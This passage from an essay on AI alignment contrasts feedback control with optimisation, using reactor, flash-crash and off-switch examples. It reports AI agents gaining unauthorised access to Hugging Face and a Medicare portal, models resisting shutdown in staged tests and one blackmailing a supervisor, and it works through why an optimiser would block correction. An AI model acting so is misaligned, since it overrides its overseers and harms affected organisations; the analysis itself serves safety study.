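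Perrier replies to a similar objection that any approach based on optimisation has this problem, which is true but gives no reason to prefer control theory. Perrier also replies that robust control methods allow for uncertainty and even for attempts to exploit the measurement. These methods generally need a limit on how large the errors can be. If the company knew that at most 5% of customers give up in silence, it could aim for a figure of 95% and be sure of helping at least 90%. Nobody knows a comparable limit for measurements of what people value.

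### How far revising the goal helps

A more promising reply is to add an outer loop that revises the goal. Wang and colleagues take this idea from Ashby, whose homeostat changed its own settings when a magnet swung too far. In their version, an inner loop keeps the agent on its task. If the same requirements fail several checks in a row, the outer loop reformulates the task or asks a person.

The outer loop can correct a goal that the agent fails to achieve, but it won't catch a bad goal that the agent achieves. If a program passes every test while doing something its user never wanted, no requirement fails, so the outer loop changes nothing. Wiener's bottle factory would have had the same problem, since it met its production target every day until the owner went bankrupt. An outer loop that relies on the same measurements as the inner one can't detect problems that those measurements don't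 capture.

Dobbe's outer loop is better in this respect because it gathers other information. Audits, accident investigations and reporting systems lead to changes in the constraints and the design, and he wants the people affected to take part. A family falsely accused of fraud can report a harm that never appears in the classifier's statistics. People often recognise a harm they could not have described in advance, so this feedback reduces how much anyone has to specify at the start.

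It also has weaknesses, as Dobbe acknowledges. People may not report problems if nothing comes of it or if they fear the report will be used against them. Organisations may behave differently when they expect an audit, and safety measures tend to decay under pressure to cut costs. In the Dutch case, the data protection agency published its findings in 2020, after thousands of families had been harmed.

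The outer loop also needs a standard. In the homeostat, Ashby set it himself. Chin and colleagues put ideals at the top of their hierarchy of goals and note that people may not have consciously chosen the beliefs and values behind them. Another loop could revise the ideals, but it would need a standard too. At some point people have to judge whether they are content with the result. Shah accepted that this can go wrong, for instance if a machine manipulates the people making the judgement. Shah concluded that someone also has to manage the process by which people learn what they want, but no instrument measures whether that process is going well.

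Bostrom's point that a machine has reason to stop people from changing its goal also applies to the simplest design for such a loop. In Shah's example, a machine keeps an estimate of what people want, updates it as they respond, and acts on the current estimate. Suppose a heating system of this kind currently aims for 20 °C and predicts that the resident will soon ask for 18. By its current estimate, 18 °C would be worse, so it would do better to lock the dial if it could. It would treat the request as another disturbance, like a draught from an open window. Russell's uncertain robot has less reason to lock the dial, because it treats the request as evidence about its objective.

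## Whether a feedback rule and a goal are the same thing

Perrier presents control theory as an alternative to current approaches to alignment, but the worked example derives its feedback rule from a cost function. If engineers can turn a cost function into a rule, and perhaps a rule back into a cost function, the two framings might describe the same machine. For some machines they do, and there are precise mathematical conditions for identifying which ones.

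### Least squares in the 1940s

Optimisation was part of cybernetics from the start. Wiener and Bigelow had a problem with the first anti-aircraft predictors they designed. As Wiener explains in *Cybernetics*, the better a predictor followed a smooth curve, the more easily a small irregularity set it oscillating, and the longer the oscillation lasted. No design was best for every track, so they had to decide what "best" meant. They chose to minimise the mean-square error, which is the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. Given the statistics of the tracks, they could then calculate the best design with the calculus of variations.

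A much simplified version shows the method. Suppose someone measures every second how far a plane is from its average course, in units that make the average squared deviation 1, and the correlation between one reading and the next is 0.8. A device predicts the next deviation by multiplying the current one by c. Its mean-square error is

1 − 1.6c + c²

The error is 0.4 for a device that assumes the deviation will persist (c = 1) and 1 for a device that assumes the plane will be back on its average course (c = 0). The error is smallest, at 0.36, when c = 0.8.

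Wiener thought this approach turned at least one kind of engineering design from an art into something closer to a science. He and Bigelow used it again to design filters that recover a message from noise.

The mean-square error is an objective function that somebody had to choose. In the preface to the 1961 edition, Wiener called it the simplest criterion, "although by no means the only usable one". Suppose one predictor of a plane's position always misses by 15 metres, while another is exactly right half the time and misses by 30 metres otherwise. Their mean-square errors are 225 and 450, so the first is better by this criterion. But if a shell damages a plane only within 10 metres, a gunner would do better with the second, because the first never places a shell close enough.

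Wiener and Bigelow used the criterion to optimise the predictor's design. The device itself was not an optimiser, because it would only apply a fixed operation to the plane's past track, without comparing one option with another.

### From a cost to a feedback rule

In the 1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which ties optimisation to feedback more closely. He started from the principle that the best way to finish a task is some first step followed by the best way to finish from wherever that step leads. Working backwards from the end gives the best action for every state the system might be in. The result is a feedback rule, because the controller measures the state and takes the action listed for it.

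Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman applied this kind of reasoning to linear systems with quadratic costs, and the cost function became central to control theory. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017) write in *Kalman on dynamics and control* that economists now remember him mainly for his filter, an algorithm that estimates changing quantities nobody can observe directly.

The simplest case has one variable. Let x be the number of degrees by which a chemical reactor is above its target temperature, and u the rate at which a controller heats it (or cools it, if u is negative). Then

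dx/dt = ax + u

If a is positive, extra heat speeds up the reaction and the reactor heats itself further. The cost, added up over all future time, is

q x² + r u²

where q is the price of being off target and r is the price of heating or cooling.

Suppose the controller follows the rule u = −kx. The deviation then changes at the rate (a − k)x, so it dies away if k is larger than a. Starting from a deviation of x₀, the total cost is

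(q + r k²) x₀² / (2(k − a))

A gain only just above a makes the cost large because the deviation lingers. A very high gain makes it large because the controller works too hard. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k² − 2ak − q/r = 0, and the solution that keeps the reactor stable is

k = a + √(a² + q/r)

Bellman's method shows that no other rule does better, including rules in which the response is not proportional to the deviation.

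With a = 1, q = 3 and r = 1, the best gain is 3. If time is in hours, a deviation of 10 degrees shrinks to about 1.4 degrees in an hour.

The same formula solves a problem much closer to Wiener's. *Duality Between Estimation and Control* (1972) credits Kalman and Richard Bucy with a principle of duality between least-squares filtering and control. Suppose random heat enters the reactor and the thermometer is noisy, so the controller has to estimate x. The controller should correct its estimate towards each new reading with a gain of a + √(a² + w/v), where w and v are the strengths of the random heat and the thermometer noise. The ratio of these two strengths replaces the ratio of the two penalties in the control problem. An engineer who can solve Wiener's kind of prediction problem for a linear system can therefore solve the matching control problem with the same equation.

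### From a feedback rule back to a cost

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of finding all the cost functions for which a given control rule is optimal. He assumed a linear process and a linear rule that do not change over time, a single control variable, a controller that can measure every state variable, and quadratic cost functions.

For the reactor, rearranging the formula gives

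q/r = k² − 2ak

With a = 1 and k = 3, the ratio q/r is 3. The rule is therefore optimal for every pair of weights with that ratio, such as q = 3 and r = 1 or q = 300 and r = 100. Behaviour does not determine a unique cost function, but in this case the ambiguity is harmless because multiplying both weights by the same number only changes the unit in which the cost is measured.

With a gain of 1.5, the reactor is stable, since the deviation changes at the rate −0.5x, but the ratio is −0.75. The rule would therefore be optimal only if the goal rewarded being off target. The totals for a reactor that starts 10 degrees too hot show what is wrong with the rule.

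| Gain k | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort | Total cost with q = 3, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 225 | 525 |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 350 |
| 3 | 25 | 225 | 300 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 266.7 | 316.7 |

A gain of 2 is better than 1.5 on both counts. The weaker correction lets the reactor go on heating itself for longer, so the controller ends up doing more work as well as holding the temperature less closely. Nobody who dislikes both deviation and effort, or even only one of them, would choose 1.5 if 2 were available. The same is true of every gain between 1 and 2. At q = 0 the formula gives exactly 2, provided that the reactor has to return to its target. (Without that condition the cheapest course would be to do nothing and let it overheat.)

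An engineer who tuned the reactor by trial and error might well stop at 1.5 because it works. Ashby's homeostat likewise stopped at the first settings that held its magnets in place. So a working feedback rule need not come from a goal of this kind.

How often this happens depends on the process. If a = −1, the reactor cools towards its target on its own, and the ratio becomes k² + 2k, which is positive for every positive gain, so any amount of negative feedback is optimal for some cost function. In general, for a feedback rule to be optimal for some cost function, the deviation has to shrink at least as fast as it would grow or shrink without control.

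It also depends on which costs one admits. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that every linear system whose feedback depends only on the current state is optimal for some quadratic cost, once the cost may include the product of state and control. If it may also include derivatives of the control, the result extends to sufficiently smooth linear rules with a memory. For a gain of 1.5 such a cost is easy to find:

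(u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3xu + 2.25x²

One can define a cost that is zero whenever the controller follows the rule u = −1.5x and positive otherwise. The rule is optimal for this cost, but only because the cost was defined from the rule. If costs like this count as goals, every controller that follows such a rule has a goal, and we learn nothing about a controller by calling it goal-directed. If the cost may depend only on deviation and effort, calling a controller goal-directed is informative because it can be false, as it is for the controller with a gain of 1.5.

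### What happens when the process changes

A gain of 3 is optimal for two different-looking costs. The first, 3x² + u², penalises temperature deviation and control effort. The second, (u + 3x)², penalises departure from the rule. The second minus the first is 6x(x + u). Since x + u is the rate at which the deviation changes, this difference is the rate of change of 3x², and over time it adds up to −3x₀² for any controller that brings the reactor back to its target. The two costs therefore rank all such controllers in the same order, so observing this reactor could not show which cost a controller was minimising.

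Suppose that a new catalyst raises a from 1 to 4. A controller that recalculates its gain from the temperature cost gets 4 + √19, or about 8.4, and the reactor is stable. A controller that minimises the cost of departing from the rule keeps the gain at 3. The temperature deviation then grows at the rate 4x − 3x = x, so the reactor overheats while the controller's cost remains exactly zero. A device with a fixed gain of 3 and no objective would do the same.

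A feedback rule and a goal that are interchangeable on one reactor can lead to different behaviour on another. This seems to be the main substantive difference between them. Control engineers know this well, because they often design a fixed rule from a cost function and then have to redesign the rule when the process changes.

The controller with a goal copes better with the new catalyst, as long as its cost is right and it has detected the change in a. But it may not be safer, because nobody observed its new response on the old reactor. At a deviation of 10 degrees, it now cools at a rate of about 84, while the fixed rule still cools at 30. If the coolant ends up in a river that the cost leaves out, the extra cooling makes the omission more serious, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. So while a fixed rule fails in new situations because it doesn't adapt, an optimiser can fail in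 them by finding a new way to minimise an incomplete cost.

The ambiguity matters for Russell's proposal too, because a machine that infers what people want from what they do faces a version of Kalman's inverse problem. If it had only watched an operator run the first reactor, it could conclude either that she cared about the temperature or that she cared about following the manual. To find out which, it would need to watch her run a different reactor or ask her. Russell's machine would at least have a reason to ask, because it remains uncertain until then.

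Real processes are seldom linear, and this adds a further difficulty. Let the process be dx/dt = f(x) + u and the rule u = −g(x). With a price of 1 on effort, Bellman's equation gives the price on the state that would make the rule optimal:

q(x) = g(x) [g(x) − 2f(x)]

Suppose the reaction runs away faster when it is far from its target, with f(x) = x + x³/100, and the controller still uses u = −3x. The formula becomes

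q(x) = 3x² − 0.06x⁴

For a deviation of one degree this is 2.94, almost the same as before. It reaches zero at about 7 degrees, and at 10 degrees it is −300. The controller can still bring the reactor back from any deviation below about 14 degrees, but between 7 and 14 degrees its response is too weak to be the best one for any sensible cost function of this form. An observer who saw only small deviations would attribute a simple goal to the controller and be wrong about how it behaves in the rare cases that matter most.

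### Holding a range or maximising a quantity

The cost functions in these examples have a minimum. Once the reactor is at its target, there is nothing more to gain, whereas a machine that maximises a quantity can always gain from having more of it. Some researchers think this difference makes goals like the thermostat's safer.

Roland Pihlakas, who designs AI safety tests based on ideas from biology and economics, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that goals with an upper limit lower the stakes of each objective and so reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour. He models these goals on homeostasis, which was also Ashby's starting point. Too much food or warmth harms an animal, just as too little does.

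A machine that scores one point for every paper clip always gains by making another. If its score is −(N − 100)², where N is the number of clips, it loses a point by making the 101st. A squared penalty also discourages the machine from neglecting one objective for another. Being 5 units off on each of two quantities gives a total penalty of 50, while being exactly right on one and 10 units off on the other gives a penalty of 100.

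Bostrom raised a serious objection to such goals in *Superintelligence*. A machine that has to make exactly a million paper clips can never be certain that it has done so, because it may have miscounted. If it maximises the probability of success, it has a reason to keep checking, and to build whatever would help it check.

The same applies to holding a temperature. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of letting the reactor leave its temperature range, and each extra safeguard, such as a spare pump or another sensor, halves that chance. The first safeguard cuts the risk by half a percentage point, the second by a quarter of a point, and the fortieth still cuts it slightly. Nothing in the goal limits how many safeguards the machine should acquire. The machine would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since the temperature might then drift.

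An upper limit on clips or degrees therefore removes the incentive to accumulate more of them, but not the incentive to accumulate means of protecting them. Designers can subtract a penalty for each safeguard. If the penalty is 0.01 percentage points, the machine stops after six safeguards, because the seventh would gain less than that. But the penalty has to cover everything the machine might take from other people, so designers again have to list what people value. If designers instead tell the machine to stop at 99% certainty, any plan that reaches 99% is acceptable, and some of those plans could be drastic.

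An ordinary thermostat raises none of these worries, because it compares the present reading with the setting and does not choose between plans. The objection is aimed at a machine that plans ahead to stay within a range, so whether it applies depends largely on whether the target works as part of a rule or as part of a goal. Limits may still reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour, as Pihlakas claims, but we should not conclude that they remove it.

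### Language models on homeostatic tasks

A good range is of little use if a system does not keep to it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models do. Because these models predict the next piece of text, many people assume they are less prone to runaway maximising than agents trained by reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave four simple tasks to two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps for each task. At every step, the model received the current state and its reward as text and replied with the amount to consume or harvest.

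Both models mostly succeeded at holding a single quantity near a target. The harder version had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, and random changes pushed them up and down. The model could raise either quantity but not lower it, so when one was too high, the model had to wait for it to fall.

From step 31 of one run, GPT-4o mini usually added 5 units more to the second quantity than the time before, going from 15 units to 325 at step 99. The run ended with that quantity 10,978 units above its target of 100. The other quantity stayed within 10 units of its target at every step that *BioBlue* prints from the run. In another run, the model regulated both quantities well for 41 steps, but then the second quantity started to climb and finished 227 units too high.

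A further task had no upper limits. The model could harvest up to 10 units a step, divided between two goods, and the more it had of one good, the less another unit was worth, so it was sensible to keep the two roughly level. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, moved through 7 and 3, 8 and 2, and 9 and 1, and from step 11 took 10 units of the first good every time. It ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A hint that the goods needed to be balanced improved the results, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini still drifted to 0 and 10 within six steps.

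Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the failures systematically resemble those of runaway optimisers. The resemblance is real, but as with the reactor, several explanations can fit the same behaviour. They suggest that the models may fall back on maximising when uncertain, or that training may have rewarded them for weighted sums of separate scores, which encourage extremes. With 10 units to divide, for example, the sum 1.1A + B is highest when all 10 go to A, whereas 1.1 log A + log B is highest when A gets about 5.2. They also suggest that a model may increasingly continue the pattern of its own recent replies instead of responding to the state.

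Some of the printed data favour this last explanation. Late in the run that finished 227 units too high, GPT-4o mini added 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and then 3 units to a quantity already more than 200 above its target. A system maximising the quantity would have had no reason to reduce the amounts, and one regulating it would have added nothing. Counting down makes sense as the continuation of a sequence. In control terms, the error was still there in the text but no longer determined the response, so the feedback loop for that quantity had failed while the loop for the other still worked.

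*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points in the same direction. It found that self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in its context, is a significant cause of failure for agents on more realistic tasks. A later abstract of *BioBlue* also proposes pattern continuation as its main hypothesis, but leaves open why the failures occur only with several objectives. The idea could be tested by hiding the earlier steps from the model. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the tasks do not strictly require those steps, since the current state contains what the model needs. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, a hidden drive to maximise would be a poor explanation of it.

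These results make it hard to judge how common the problem is. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that some runs succeeded to the end and that models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong. It favours studying individual runs because averages would hide failures that start at different steps. This is a fair way to identify patterns, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. The reward formula also includes a positive term for consumption alongside its penalties for leaving the range, which may have encouraged the models to consume too much. Both models are small and now old, and no independent team appears to have repeated the tests, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that a model can follow a bounded target given in plain words for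 dozens of steps and then stop following it.

### What the translation leaves open

For a linear process with a known cost function, the first dispute is largely about wording. An engineer can derive the best rule from the cost function, and can often derive a cost function from the rule. The disagreement becomes substantive when the process changes or the system starts to plan, because a rule and a goal that previously led to the same actions may then lead to different ones.

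Translating between the rule and the cost doesn't help in choosing the target, because both start from a target somebody has already chosen. It also doesn't help with a faulty thermometer, because Kalman assumes that the controller can measure the state. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained AI system has anything like a stable cost.

The equations also do not include the operator who might have to step in. With the new catalyst and the old gain of 3, a deviation of 1 degree grows to 2.7 degrees after an hour, 7.4 after two and 20 after three. If she checks the gauge every half hour, she can raise the gain in time, whether the designer described the controller as a feedback rule or a goal, but she could not do so if the same growth took three seconds.

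## Whether people can correct a machine that acts faster than they do

The reactor may overheat too fast for its operator to correct it, but it does nothing to stop her, so she would succeed with a faster gauge and valve. A machine that plans ahead might also have a reason to stop her from correcting it, and then faster equipment might not be enough. Late and blocked corrections can both end in an overheated reactor, but they need different remedies.

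### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, according to the edited summary of the SEC and CFTC report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares, and the company was selling them to protect itself in case shares it already owned lost value. It left the selling to a program with an instruction to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard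 to price or time. For an earlier sale of this kind, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price, time and volume into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the offers to buy E-minis had shrunk by 55% since the morning. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and avoid holding many contracts for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then started to sell as well. Between 2:41 and 2:45 the price fell by about 3%. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency programs passed the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's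 program sell faster.

The price then fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 a safeguard program at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

A rough model shows how the selling program could have driven itself. Let S(t) be the number of contracts it sells in minute t. Suppose each of these leads to m contracts of trading in that minute, counting the original sale and every resale, and that all other business adds B contracts. Then

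S(t+1) = 0.09 × [B + m S(t)]

Sales settle at a steady level if 0.09m is less than 1 and keep growing if it is more, so the threshold for m is about 11 trades per contract. If nobody resells, m is 1 and the program is very stable. If m is 15, sales grow at least twentyfold in ten minutes. The summary gives no figure for m, so we cannot conclude from the model that this loop was unstable on the day. Under the model, though, an engineer could have tested the program in a quiet market and found nothing wrong with it.

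In control-theoretic terms, the program had the wrong sensor and was part of a positive feedback loop. It measured trading volume instead of how many people were willing to buy, and the regulators' staff warned that high volume is not a reliable sign of willing buyers, especially when prices are moving sharply. Someone who starts from goals would look first at the order. The company presumably wanted protection at a reasonable price, but like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, it got only what it specified. If the order had included a lowest acceptable price, the program would have stopped selling during the fall, however high the volume was.

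A better order from one seller would not have changed how the other programs behaved. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of E-mini trades from that day and the three days before it. They found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The combined net holdings of these firms and the other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Each firm limited its own risk, and none had the job of keeping the market orderly.

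Some analysts question the fund's part in the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute at once against waiting buyers. If so, the program would be a less likely cause. But they also cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen in which half of the program's orders were market orders, which do execute at once.

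### Why the pause worked

The five-second pause is good evidence for the control-theoretic framing because it helped without any change to the fund's order. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, at more than twice its earlier rate, yet prices rose.

The exchange's safeguard stopped the market automatically at 2:45:28. It stops trading when a cascade of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points in either direction, or about half a percent. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through, and an auction then sets the new starting price. People made the correction in advance, by choosing the range and the five-second length of the pause. Wiener expected trouble whenever two controllers work at very different speeds, and the exchange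 avoided some of it by using a controller as fast as the traders.

This brings back a specification problem, but a much smaller one, because the designers needed to know only how sudden a fall would justify a pause, not the right price of an E-mini. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee concluded that the pause had worked well on 6 May but that five seconds might be too short after a major news event. After bad news, the lower price may also be correct, and the safeguard cannot determine whether it is.

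Other pauses on the same afternoon made matters worse. When E-mini prices fell, many firms' trading programs stopped automatically so that people could check what was happening. According to MarketWatch's summary, they had to work out whether their data were wrong, how much they had lost and whether their trades would stand. Many then withdrew from the market. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of the shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but because many stopped at once, hardly anyone was left to buy. Some shares traded for a cent or less and others for as much as $100,000.

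Most prices returned to normal by about 3:00, roughly 15 minutes after the firms' programs had stopped. People could judge the situation well enough, but they were far too slow for a market that could fall 1.7% in 15 seconds. Late correction still helped because people could undo some of the damage. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Trades closer to the 2:40 prices stood, so someone who had sold at half price had to accept the loss. The authorities also began automatically pausing trading for five minutes in any share from a trial group if its price had changed by 10% within five minutes.

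### Detection times in two incidents of 2026

The exchange's safeguard acted within 14 minutes of the start of the sale. In two incidents involving AI agents in 2026, people took far longer to notice that anything was wrong.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models it was evaluating had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a technical report in August, OpenAI dated the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. It detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and took its first containment measures on 20 July. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents carried out much of the intrusion within 13 hours.

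The other incident involved a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the portal on 19 June, according to Australian parliamentary documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past activity. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency took the portal offline on 15 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the access to 18 June, 84 days before the email.

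| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From first access to detection by OpenAI | 8 days | up to 54 days |
| From detection to notice to the affected organisation | 1 day | at least 29 days |
| From notice to containment | same day | 5 days |

Slower agents would have made little difference. If their 13 hours at Hugging Face had instead been six and a half days, twelve times as long, they would still have finished before OpenAI noticed. Most of the delay was in detection, as in Wiener's comparison with the patient whose legs send no signals to his brain.

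Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk by OpenAI that OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether the attack affected it, and learned only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. An earlier Reuters account, in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, also said that OpenAI made this discovery well after the threat was contained. OpenAI alleged "several inaccuracies" in that account but did not specify them.

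OpenAI reported that one of its teams observed disallowed internet access around 26 May, 55 days before the containment. Staff investigated after an alert on 27 June but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, they took the affected service offline the same day and resumed the evaluations two days later. Unauthorised internet access began again on 8 July. In September a researcher traced related activity at Hugging Face back to 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed that event, but other researchers thought the activity went beyond what its report described. On 27 June, at least, people had data and time to act but did not recognise how serious the problem was.

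In the Australian case, OpenAI knew about the breach for about four weeks before it told anyone affected. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it would have been better to send partial information sooner. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister wanted an investigation to explain why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

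These intervals measure lateness. They provide no evidence about whether an agent would obstruct a correction that came in time.

### Why an optimiser might prevent correction

Suppose an optimiser's objective gives it 10 points for finishing a job and none if someone switches it off first. It estimates a 50% chance that someone will. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 5 points. If it can take a step that lowers the chance to 10%, its expected score is 9, minus any points it loses by taking the step. In this calculation, the person at the switch is an obstacle to finishing the job, just as a flat battery would be.

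The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) presents and criticises. Thornley considers an agent that can affect how likely someone is to press a shutdown button. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences, it will try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody does. If it prefers what happens after shutdown, it will try to press the button itself.

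One assumption is that tampering with the button matters to the agent only through its results. A designer could try to change this by penalizing tampering itself. In the example above, a penalty of 5 points would reduce the 9 to 4, and the machine would score higher by leaving the switch alone. But the penalty has to outweigh everything the machine could gain from tampering and cover every way of doing it.

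Thorstad points out a gap in Bostrom's argument that almost any final goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent could likewise prefer to continue and still stop on request, so having goals doesn't by itself imply that a machine will resist shutdown. Thorstad's point doesn't apply to a machine whose only objective is to finish the job, because it has no other goal that could favor stopping.

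### The off-switch model

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues use a simple game to work out when a machine that is uncertain about what people want would let a person switch it off. A robot moves first and can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's payoff is the value of the outcome to the person, but the robot is uncertain what that value is.

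Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. An overseer who never makes a mistake would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

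0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%, so the robot should consult even an overseer who is only slightly better than a coin toss.

If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e. It now waits only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. The robot will therefore act without waiting for an overseer who errs a fifth of the time, even though she is no less reliable than before.

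| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Robot waits if the overseer's error rate is below | Otherwise the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 43% | switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 18% | acts at once |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2% | acts at once |

The last column matters because a robot that declines to wait may be giving up the action, as it does at 0.6, rather than resisting the overseer. It bypasses the overseer only when it is fairly confident, and if it is certain, it will not wait for anyone who ever makes mistakes.

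The probability in the first column is the robot's own estimate, and it may be wrong. Suppose the robot's estimate is 0.9, the true probability is 0.6, and the overseer errs 20% of the time. Acting at once is then worth −2 points, and waiting is worth 3.2. A designer could require the robot always to wait. This would lose 0.2 points if the robot's estimate is right and gain 5.2 if the true probability is 0.6. Thorstad argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a "high safety tax" on performance. In this example the loss is small, but only because the overseer is fairly reliable and the delay itself does no harm.

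A fast machine usually loses something by waiting. If waiting loses it c points, the robot at 0.9 waits only when e is below (2 − c)/11. A loss of 1 point halves the threshold to 9%, and at 2 points the robot would not wait even for a perfect overseer. An overseer with one second to decide will probably also err more often than one with an hour. Speed can therefore lead the robot to resist correction, rather than just making correction arrive too late, even if the robot's only aim is to benefit the person.

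The exact thresholds depend on these invented numbers and on the assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally likely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of beliefs and human error, and proves that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

### A controlled process that predicts its controller

In ordinary control theory, the process does not predict what the controller will do. Water in a tank responds to the heater, but it does not change in anticipation before the heater comes on. An engineer who has calculated a safe gain from the delay can therefore keep using that gain as long as the tank stays the same.

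Wiener and Bigelow faced one opponent who anticipated them, the pilot under fire, but physical limits on how he could turn made him partly predictable. Overseers may not know of any similar limit on a program that can search for ways around a restriction.

Control theory can still describe a simpler kind of opposition. Suppose that a householder sets the heating to 20 °C, while a second machine in the same room aims for 24 °C. Every minute the first controller removes a fraction k of the room's distance from 20, and the second removes a fraction j of its distance from 24. If the two fractions add up to less than 2, the temperature settles at

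T = (20k + 24j) / (k + j)

With equal gains, the room settles at 22 °C. If the second machine's gain is ten times the householder's, it settles at about 23.6 °C, and turning the dial down by 2 degrees lowers the temperature by less than 0.2 degrees. This happens even though the room is stable and there is no delay. The householder can respond by raising their gain, but the other machine's designer can raise its gain too. A machine that plans could also remove the dial from the wall, which the equation doesn't account for.

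### Tests on language models

Most of the evidence on whether AI models resist correction comes from staged tests. In one of the two tests that Thorstad discusses, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down. The model blackmailed him to try to stop the shutdown.

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down, and they counted it as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. When the researchers told it that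 shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate fell to 2%.

The models may have treated shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems, as the argument about optimisers predicts, or they may have followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions. Thorstad doesn't find the initial result surprising, because the models had a task and nothing indicated that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind, who found that three leading models stopped avoiding shutdown once the instructions explained how to comply. The avoidance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

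That last result is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, because the news should have strengthened such a drive. It is weaker evidence against a drive to complete the task, since leaving the maths problems to a more capable successor could be consistent with that drive.

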